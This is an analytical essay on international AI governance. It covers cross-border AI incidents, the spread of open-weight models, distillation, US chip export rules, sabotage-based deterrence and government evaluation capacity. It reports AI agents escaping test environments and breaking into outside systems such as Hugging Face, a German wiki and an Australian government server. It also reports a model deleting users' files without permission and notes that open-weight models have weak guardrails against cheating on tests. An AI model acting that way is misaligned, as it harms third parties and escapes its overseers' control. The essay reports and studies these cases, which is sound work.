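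Because the site was German, European law may have applied. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The United States had no such requirement. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) notes that the European Commission received a formal report on the German case. A foreign regulator therefore had information that American legislators had requested but not received.

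There are probably more cases. Reuters reported that Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI, had counted 18 further sites that OpenAI's agents used between May and July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face intrusion. In September, the company adopted a voluntary scheme for reporting such behaviour and published six more reports with it in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Outsiders mostly depend on developers to search their own records, so a company that does not search will appear to have had no incidents.

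Nobody intended these incidents as attacks. They happened in training or tests, often with safeguards turned down so that testers could measure what a model could do. A criminal or an intelligence service could deliberately send an agent abroad by the same route. It is then much harder to establish whether the attack came from another country, as the British government found after the attack on its Department for Work and Pensions.

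### Capabilities that spread

A developer can stop its own agent, as OpenAI did in July, but it cannot stop a capability that has spread, because people in other countries can then use it on their own machines, under their own laws or none. A capability can spread when a developer releases an open-weight model, a thief copies the model's files, or a competitor distils the model.

Release is the simplest of these, and it is legal. In July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* noted that outside evaluations found it comparable to leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are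 open (with an asterisk)* reported that Moonshot then published all the parameters under a restrictive licence. Such a licence will do little to restrain a criminal gang, though it will restrain a company that has lawyers and customers.

The test in which Kimi K3 reached the open internet shows how quickly an open-weight model can spread between countries. Within weeks of its launch in China, an American firm was running it on test software from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to RANE (2026). Unlike the American models in the table, it did not break into any systems. That is weak evidence that it is safer, because the answers it needed were freely available, and researchers noted that an open-weight model has fewer guardrails against cheating, as Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) reported. If a fault turned up in Kimi K3, Moonshot could publish a corrected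 version but could not make anybody delete the old one, whereas Google could correct a fault in Gemini for every customer.

The spread of capabilities also helps defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines to deal with the intrusion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A government that kept foreign open-weight models out of its country would deprive its own companies of this kind of help, while foreign attackers would still have the models.

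Distillation is harder to classify because it begins with ordinary use of a product. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and any reasoning it shows, and then trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The imitation may be good at some tasks and poor at others. It may not refuse dangerous requests that the original would refuse, and the original developer cannot monitor how people use it.

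On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

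Both positions are partly right. Distillation is a standard technique, but the American complaint is about whose model the Chinese companies queried, how often, and in breach of what terms. A breach of a company's terms is normally for the company and its lawyers to handle. The American agencies treated it as a security matter because they believe it helps a rival state catch up. Whether they are right depends on how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

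The evidence on how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones is poor. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits better with what it takes to build a model like Kimi K3. Answers from an American model can improve a Chinese one a great deal, but the developer still needs a strong model to start with, a lot of computing power, and engineers who can run training at that scale. Distillation also cannot explain a method that a Chinese company discovers first. These points don't establish how much distillation contributes overall, and it might still account for most of the progress on particular skills, such as writing software.

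A cleaner test would be to shut Chinese companies out of American models and see whether the gap widened, but Washington is also tightening its controls on AI chips, so either measure could explain a wider gap. If distillation is the main reason the gap is not already wider, American companies could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities by policing their own customers. If distillation is only a minor reason, policing would annoy honest users and change little. Either way, once a Chinese company publishes its model, people in every other country can use its capabilities.

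### Foreign users and the cloud

Most people who use a frontier model don't have a copy of it. They use it over the internet, and the data centre that runs it may be on another continent. A hacker in one country can therefore use a model in a second country to help attack a hospital in a third.

A developer keeps more control over a model it hosts than over one it has released. It can ask customers who they are, refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It can also block whole countries. In 2026 the US government considered limiting foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but held off after the company added guardrails, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026).

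Sorting users by country has practical drawbacks. Users can hide their country by using an intermediary or a stolen account, and many criminals live in the developer's own country. Limits on foreigners would also have restricted allied governments and companies that wanted the models for defence.

Restricting access to even a much smaller group of users can fail. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of testers access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos, which it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes how a group from a private online forum reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement. A person familiar with the matter said that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. The group could use Mythos but had not taken its files, so Anthropic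 could still cut off their access once it identified them.

Cloud access also helps capabilities spread, since a company has to query a model to distil it. A single customer asking about chemistry may look harmless to the developer, and so may each of a thousand accounts that belong to one competitor. The developer sees the requests but often doesn't know who is making them or how the answers will be used. A foreign government may know the people involved but have no access to the requests.

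### Physical harm that travels

Nobody has traced a disease outbreak to help from an AI system, so this risk is still a forecast. But contagious diseases are known to spread across borders.

In February 2003 a doctor from southern China who had caught SARS, then an unknown disease, stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong. Other guests caught it from him and carried it to Singapore, Vietnam and Canada. By the time health authorities had contained the epidemic that summer, about 8,000 people had fallen ill and nearly 800 had died. A person who released a contagious agent deliberately would have no more control than that doctor over where it went. If the attacker had used an AI model to help make the agent, the model's developer, the attacker and most of the victims could all be in different countries, and strict rules in the victims' countries would not have stopped the attack.

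Weapons that do not spread from person to person are less likely to cause harm across borders. In 1995, members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. They killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but the gas dispersed and the harm remained in Tokyo. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, and the harm from the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 was confined to the United States. An AI system that helped with either kind of attack would be a grave danger to the country concerned. Other governments would have reason to fear a similar attack on their own soil, but not that the original attack would spread to them. Government lists of AI risks often group biological and chemical weapons together, but contagion is a good reason to separate them when discussing international cooperation.

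Some physical harm spreads between countries through shared infrastructure. In September 2003, a fault on a power line in Switzerland set off a blackout across almost all of Italy. Attackers who used AI to disable part of one country's grid could cause the same kind of failure in a neighboring country. Geography limits this danger because a failure of this kind spreads only between connected grids.

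### An accident mistaken for an attack

The last route is misinterpretation. If an AI agent from one country accidentally breaks into another country's systems, the second country's government may mistake this for a deliberate attack and respond to it as one. Christopher LaRoche made this argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. As summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), LaRoche thinks Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for when an incident calls for a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one, even though they have agreed to set up a channel for alerts.

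A well-known precedent from outside AI occurred on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Aides to President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase that he would have used to order a nuclear strike. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar operators. Similarly, though on a much smaller scale, the email about the Medicare breach arrived in the right country but took days to reach the people who needed it.

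No public evidence shows that any government mistook one of the 2026 incidents for an attack by another state. In several cases this was hardly possible at the time, because the victims hadn't noticed the intrusion. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected it, and Services Australia learned of its own from OpenAI. An intrusion is most likely to be mistaken for a state attack when the victim discovers it before the developer explains it. Hugging Face was in that position when it announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, four days before OpenAI worked out that the agent was its own.

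As a company, Hugging Face responded by repairing its systems and investigating. A defence ministry that found a foreign AI agent in its network might spend those days preparing to retaliate. The agent's behaviour would not necessarily reassure the ministry. In the Medicare case, the agent entered quietly, listed files, read internal settings and left a small test file behind, as a competent spy might.

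An explanation from the other side may not settle the matter. Australia could accept OpenAI's account fairly easily because the United States is an ally and the breach was small. If a Chinese company's AI agent had entered an American military network, Beijing might call it a mistake in a test, but a government that had ordered the intrusion would say the same. American officials would want to see records of the test, and the company might be unwilling to hand them over because they would reveal how it trains its models. The danger of misreading an incident therefore comes from distrust as much as from slow communication, and it is greatest between the governments that find it hardest to talk.

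Nobody can estimate with any confidence how likely such a mistake is. Governments have lived with unexplained cyber intrusions for decades and have usually answered them with investigations, accusations or sanctions. They also tend to have more time than Yeltsin did, since most intrusions don't force a decision within minutes. Agents add more intrusions that no human planned. That could lead officials to make the opposite mistake, also a dangerous one, and dismiss a real attack as another escaped test.

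### Harms that stay at home

Many AI harms do not cross borders by any of these routes. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report on the country's welfare system because it contained citations that an OpenAI model had invented, according to the OECD's *Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors* (2025). The model was American, but the report and the client were Australian. The government found a remedy at home by asking for its money back, and a treaty would not have helped.

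A harm can also occur around the world without spreading from one country to another. According to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), software developers in various countries reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. Each developer suffered a separate loss, which a local backup could have reversed. OpenAI could correct the fault for all of them at once, and it had a commercial reason to do so. One country's losses do not put another in danger, though governments may want to share information about such faults, as they do about unsafe cars.

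National law can reach a foreign product too. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Canadian privacy regulators investigated whether OpenAI had lawfully handled the personal information of people in Canada in connection with ChatGPT. They did not need an agreement with the US government to begin. National law can also deal with cases where an employer uses a biased hiring tool or a benefits office relies on a faulty model, because local courts can reach the people responsible.

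The claim that all AI risk is global is therefore an overstatement. A government can use it as an excuse to wait for a world agreement before fixing problems in its own departments. It can also fill talks between rivals with problems that neither needs the other's help to solve, leaving less time for contagious agents or military accidents, where each depends on what the other does.

An incident that crosses a border is not necessarily serious. The German and Australian cases both crossed borders, and the known damage was a vandalised website and access to some statistics and internal files. An attack by a domestic gang on a single hospital could be far worse. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agent got in through a weakness in the Australian government's own server, which Services Australia could have repaired without involving another country.

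## How much can one government do alone?

A government can do much to improve AI safety without another government's consent. It can strengthen its own defences and regulate the developers on its territory. It can also block chip sales to a rival, try to keep its own companies ahead, and threaten to retaliate against a state that endangers it. Each of these measures works only up to a point, and some push other governments into taking more risks.

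### Rules at home and stronger defences

A government has the most power over companies that it can inspect, fine or shut down. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so one American state can regulate much of the world's frontier AI development.

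A government with no frontier developers can still set conditions for selling in its market, as the European Union does in its AI Act. Companies will usually accept the conditions if the market is large enough, but they can also stay out, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Conditions on sales do little about a model that a developer uses only internally, and they don't apply to a foreign company that never sells there.

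Defences work against attackers from any country, and against AI agents that nobody deliberately sent. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware disrupted at least a third of National Health Service trusts in England. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier. The British and American governments later blamed North Korea for the attack. Installing a fix like this threatens no other country, and the hospitals could have done it without North Korea's agreement.

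A free fix had already been available, though, and many hospitals hadn't installed it. A country has a huge number of old computers, and an attacker needs only one that somebody forgot to update. Defences are also weaker against a contagious disease, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Nobody yet knows what an adequate defence would be against an AI system that people can no longer control.

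### The American chip rule of November 2026

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. Customs officers can count chips and stop them at a port, which they can't do with software. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's AI development by restricting the chips that Chinese companies can buy. But a Chinese company can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet.

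According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, the Singapore-registered company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was based in China. American officials also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips into China, which it denies. Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of the chips in an audit, but later said it had identified substantially all of them. Grunewald estimated that smuggled and rented chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI computing power.

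The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had already closed one gap. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters that chips for a company based in China needed a licence even if the company would use them elsewhere. The remaining gap was rentals. BIS filed a rule on these on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the fullest account of the rule. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A licence is also required if a data centre buys chips for other customers and later uses them to serve Chinese customers. Data centres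 that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips of similar speed. Without a licence, a data centre can therefore rent to Chinese companies little more than a third of the computing power DeepSeek used two years ago.

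The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that operate as one. A Chinese company could still rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected sites. It would struggle to train a large model that way, but could more easily run a finished model for customers.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Stan (2026) noted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file monthly reports, as well as the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

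Suppliers reacted quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). The effect on Chinese models is less certain. Unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, may have to postpone its next flagship model until 2027.

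These predictions came from people at companies with an interest in the outcome, a week after the rule took effect. Z.AI has also begun to adapt. On 23 November it released a 750-billion-parameter model and said that a new design let it match models three or four times the size. Chip controls become less effective as engineers learn to do more with fewer chips. Distillation is another way to do this, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) pointed out.

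Other gaps remain. Nanos and colleagues observed that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. They also calculated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had already ended up in China, and the new rule provides no way to recover them.

The United States wrote this rule alone but needs other governments' help to enforce it. American agents checked on Megaspeed in Singapore with Singaporean police, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Members of Congress want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. The Commerce Department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties, including import restrictions. A small country may comply under such a threat but still look for another supplier.

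A control can also fail because the government that imposed it changes its mind. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's powerful H200, and began to consider them case by case (Baker McKenzie, *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*). The rule in the Federal Register (2026) capped sales of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Ten months later, the government tightened the rules on rentals. In its announcement, BIS (2026) took the unusual step of stating that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid upsetting relations with China.

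The rule could improve safety by delaying dangerous capabilities. If Moonshot publishes its next open-weight model six months late, hospitals and banks around the world have six more months to fix their software. But the rule sets no safety conditions, and a Chinese developer that is short of chips may even cut back on testing, which also uses chips. The rule's supporters have mostly defended it on grounds other than safety. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

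### Deterrence by sabotage

A government could also threaten to stop a rival's project outright. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if one state alone built AI far more capable than people, it might use the AI to dominate every other state, or might lose control of it. Rivals could accept neither outcome, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that the great powers are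 already in it because data centres are large, visible and easy to damage.

Under the deterrence strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed, a state would start with spying and covert cyberattacks to spoil a rival's training run. If these failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and finally with missiles. The three also wanted states to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and wanted the United States to make more of its own chips in case it lost access to Taiwan's.

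Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected to comparing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, whereas MAIM requires it to attack first, possibly on the territory of a nuclear power, because of what an AI system might later do. A leader may reasonably doubt that a rival would take that risk, in which case the threat wouldn't deter them.

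It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, makes the lack of a clear red line part of its case. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that spies may not see a breakthrough coming. They can count chips and measure electricity use, but neither reveals a better algorithm. A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or bomb a harmless one.

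Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing mainly that deterrence can be imperfect and still be better than the alternatives. States have sabotaged weapons programmes on incomplete information before. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich far more uranium.

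Stuxnet supports the claim that states will attempt sabotage, but it also suggests that sabotage delays a programme rather than ending it. An AI developer that had suffered such an attack could spread its work over more sites and hide it better, which would make the next project harder to watch. MAIM is more convincing as a warning of what frightened governments may do than as a policy. Even its proponents advised states to make clear which projects would provoke an attack, and a state can't do that without communicating with its rivals.

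### Weakest links and best shots

How much a government can achieve alone depends partly on what kind of public good AI safety is. A public good benefits everybody, including people who did nothing to provide it. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island whose residents each build a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea floods the whole island through the lowest wall, so everyone's safety is a weakest-link good, which depends on whoever builds least. Hirshleifer contrasted this with a city that several missile batteries defend against a single incoming missile. The city's safety is a best-shot good, because only one battery has to hit the missile.

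Scott Barrett applied these ideas to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem because the virus could have spread again from any country where it survived. Health workers had to pursue it as far as Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in 1977. Deflecting an asteroid would be a best-shot problem because one rich country could do it for everyone, and would have good reason to even if nobody else paid.

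AI safety includes both best-shot and weakest-link problems. Finding a reliable way to keep powerful models under control is a best-shot problem. If one laboratory finds a method and publishes it, every developer can use it, so a single government could pay for the research on its own. Keeping a dangerous model out of circulation is a weakest-link problem, because one careless release or theft is enough to let it spread. Some problems change from the first kind to the second. If a safety method is expensive to apply, then once it has been found, the world's safety depends on the developer least willing to pay for it.

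Preventing accidents falls between the two, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two countries have five frontier developers each, and every developer has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of a failure that harms other countries. The chance of at least one such failure in a given year is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

| What the countries do (all numbers invented) | Yearly chance of at least one harmful failure |
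|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3% |
| One country cuts the chance to 0.2% for each of its five developers | 10.5% |
| That country cuts the chance to zero, and the other does nothing | 9.6% |
| Both countries cut the chance to 0.2% for each developer | 2.0% |

In this example, acting alone removes a little over two-fifths of the danger, a worthwhile reduction. If safety were a pure weakest-link good, acting alone would remove none of the danger. But once the country has cut the chance at home to 0.2 per cent, even eliminating it would take less than one further percentage point off the total. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the other country's developers, so helping them improve would now do far more good than another round of rules at home.

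The result depends on the assumptions. If nine of the ten developers were in the country that acted, that country could cut the total to just under 4 per cent by itself. The failures may also be linked, since developers copy one another's methods and could all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where a common flaw makes all ten fail together or not at all, the starting risk is only 2 per cent. One country's precautions would then not change the chance of at least one failure, because the other country's developers would still fail whenever the flaw appeared.

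The example also assumes that neither country responds to what the other does.

### How going alone can provoke others

Political scientists have studied such responses since John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and neither side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. A state can worry a little less when a rival builds fortresses, for example, because they can't be used to invade.

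A government can protect its hospitals from cyberattack without alarming others. A large new data centre is more worrying because its owner could use it for medical research or for developing cyberweapons, and foreign observers can't tell which from a satellite photograph. Restricting a rival's access to chips differs from both because the aim is to hold the rival back.

China's government objected to the chip rule within a day. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

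China has carried out such a threat before. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later, China announced broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for electronics, cars and weapons. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met that October, both governments suspended these measures for a year. This trade retaliation is not evidence that American controls led any Chinese developer to neglect safety, and China had strong reasons to pursue AI and make its own chips even without those controls.

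*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of how a race could erode safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows teams down because a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

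A team gets a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 1 dislikes a rival's safe win as much as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, as long as the win is safe.

When two teams know each other's capability, the second team can overtake the leader only by setting its safety level below the leader's by at least the size of the lead. It will do so only if it prefers a riskier victory of its own to letting the leader win. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance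 of disaster falls to 40 per cent. If the enmity is no greater than the lead, the leader takes no risk.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, telling teams more about one another's capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows it is only just behind also knows that it could win by giving up a little safety.

The model simplifies by assuming one race with one winner, in which safety work always puts a team at a disadvantage. In practice, customers avoid unreliable products, so some safety work pays for itself. The model still explains how teams that all fear a disaster can choose to risk one.

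### Whether a lead buys time

Supporters of chip controls can use the same model to defend them. A developer can stop to test its system if it is far ahead, but not if it is barely ahead. Supporters therefore argue that if the United States slows China down, American developers gain months for safety work. This is a serious argument, and the formula supports it as long as the level of enmity stays the same.

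But controls may raise both the lead and the enmity. Suppose a government increases its lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raises the enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the race becomes more dangerous although the leader is further ahead. These numbers are invented too, and nobody has measured how much real controls change either one. A government that wants a safer lead therefore has reason to watch how frightened its rival is.

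A national lead in AI gives developers time for safety work only if the government makes them all slow down together, or if they agree to. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete with one another. If OpenAI paused for six months to test a model, Anthropic and Google would overtake it, however far behind China's Moonshot was. The United States could require a joint slowdown by law without China's agreement. So far it has worked much harder on extending its lead than on deciding how to use it.

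A country can lose its lead in AI overnight if its models are stolen. Oddly, the chip rule also repealed most of a January 2025 regulation that included a control on exporting the parameters of some AI models, though the government had never enforced that regulation. A state that restricts chips but guards its models poorly may be protecting the less valuable of the two.

### Would two governments be enough?

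Most frontier developers are in the United States or China. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, but its parent company is American, and the French company Mistral has generally trailed the leaders. One could conclude that "international cooperation" on frontier AI means an agreement between Washington and Beijing. In the invented example, two governments bring the risk down from 18 per cent to 2 per cent on their own, and two parties can bargain more easily than 190.

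This view is largely right about how companies train the most capable models. Other governments have less to decide there, but several control something both powers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. Malaysia and Singapore host data centres and can inspect them. The European Union can refuse access to its market. A country with none of these advantages can still repair its own systems, test models before its public services adopt them, and pay for safety research that everyone can use.

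The view is much weaker when applied to misuse. Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on every detail of how companies should train open-weight models, police in other countries would still have to find people misusing the models already in circulation.

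## What technical capacity does a government need, and who has it?

A government that wants to regulate AI developers, warn hospitals about a new kind of attack or negotiate with a rival has to know what current AI systems can do. Many governments lack the technical knowledge to find out and rely on the big companies to regulate themselves, as The Star reported in May 2026. A few have begun to employ people who can check what the companies tell them.

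### What officials have to find out

The basic task is evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. One test covers only the models that exist at the time, so officials also need to repeat it on each new model and work out how fast abilities are growing. After an incident, investigators must establish from computer records whether an AI system was involved, whose it was, and whether anybody told it to act as it did.

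A government also needs someone who can explain the findings to a minister, sometimes within hours. Jade Leung was both the chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The people running the tests therefore had direct access to the prime minister's office. But when Leung stepped back for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, the government had to fill two senior posts at once.

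Diplomats also need technical help. A negotiator could win a promise not to build models above some level of ability, then learn that nobody can measure that ability. The Prime Minister's Office says the institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Officials also have to judge models built abroad. This is easiest with open-weight models, because testers can run them without asking the developer. In July 2026 the British and American testing bodies found that China's Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability, although it had looked comparable in some other evaluations. The AI Security Institute also found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.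 Once a closed model can break into a certain kind of hospital system, a health ministry may therefore have only about half a year to protect those systems before anyone can do the same with a free model.

Testers cannot do comparable work on a model that a foreign company keeps for its own use. To learn about such a model, a government depends on its spies or on what the other side chooses to tell it.

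### Why not leave it to the developers?

Developers know their own models better than any official does. But a company that sells a model has a reason to play down its dangers, and may also have a reason to exaggerate them, because calling a model too dangerous to release suggests that it is very capable.

Both suspicions arose in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and started an effort worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, and Anthropic's own word could not settle the dispute. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe, as Epoch AI noted in a review of the public evidence.

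Even an honest company can't test a rival's unreleased model, and it usually doesn't know what the intelligence services know about a hostile state's weapons programme. Developers also have a conflict of interest when they advise a government on whether to restrict them. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

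Public testers still get much of their evidence from the companies, as the institute did for its November letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. A government with its own specialists can at least judge which of a company's figures are meaningful and ask for any that are missing.

### One test from start to finish

Mythos Preview also illustrates how a government test works. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave it to the British institute, the only government body outside the United States to get access. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement.

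No law obliged Anthropic to do this. In a voluntary arrangement, the developer and the testers have to agree on which version of the model the testers will get, how long they will have it, whether its safeguards will be on, and who may see the results. Later tests of the same model showed that the version matters a good deal.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task that the institute set the model. In one kind, capture-the-flag, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

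Each of these tasks tests one skill in isolation, but a real attacker has to chain many steps together. So the institute also built "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to work its way through. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates the 32-step attack on a company that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

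Ten attempts are a small sample, so a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent could plausibly have finished three times. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because it also counts how far the model got when it failed.

Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The testers noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. Some weeks later Anthropic gave them a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A government that had relied on the first result would have been wrong about Cooling Tower within weeks, even though no new product had been released.

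The AI Security Institute compares models with people to give such scores a meaning outside the laboratory. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed human experts on more than a third of its shorter cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The institute uses these times to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in expert working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent reliability.

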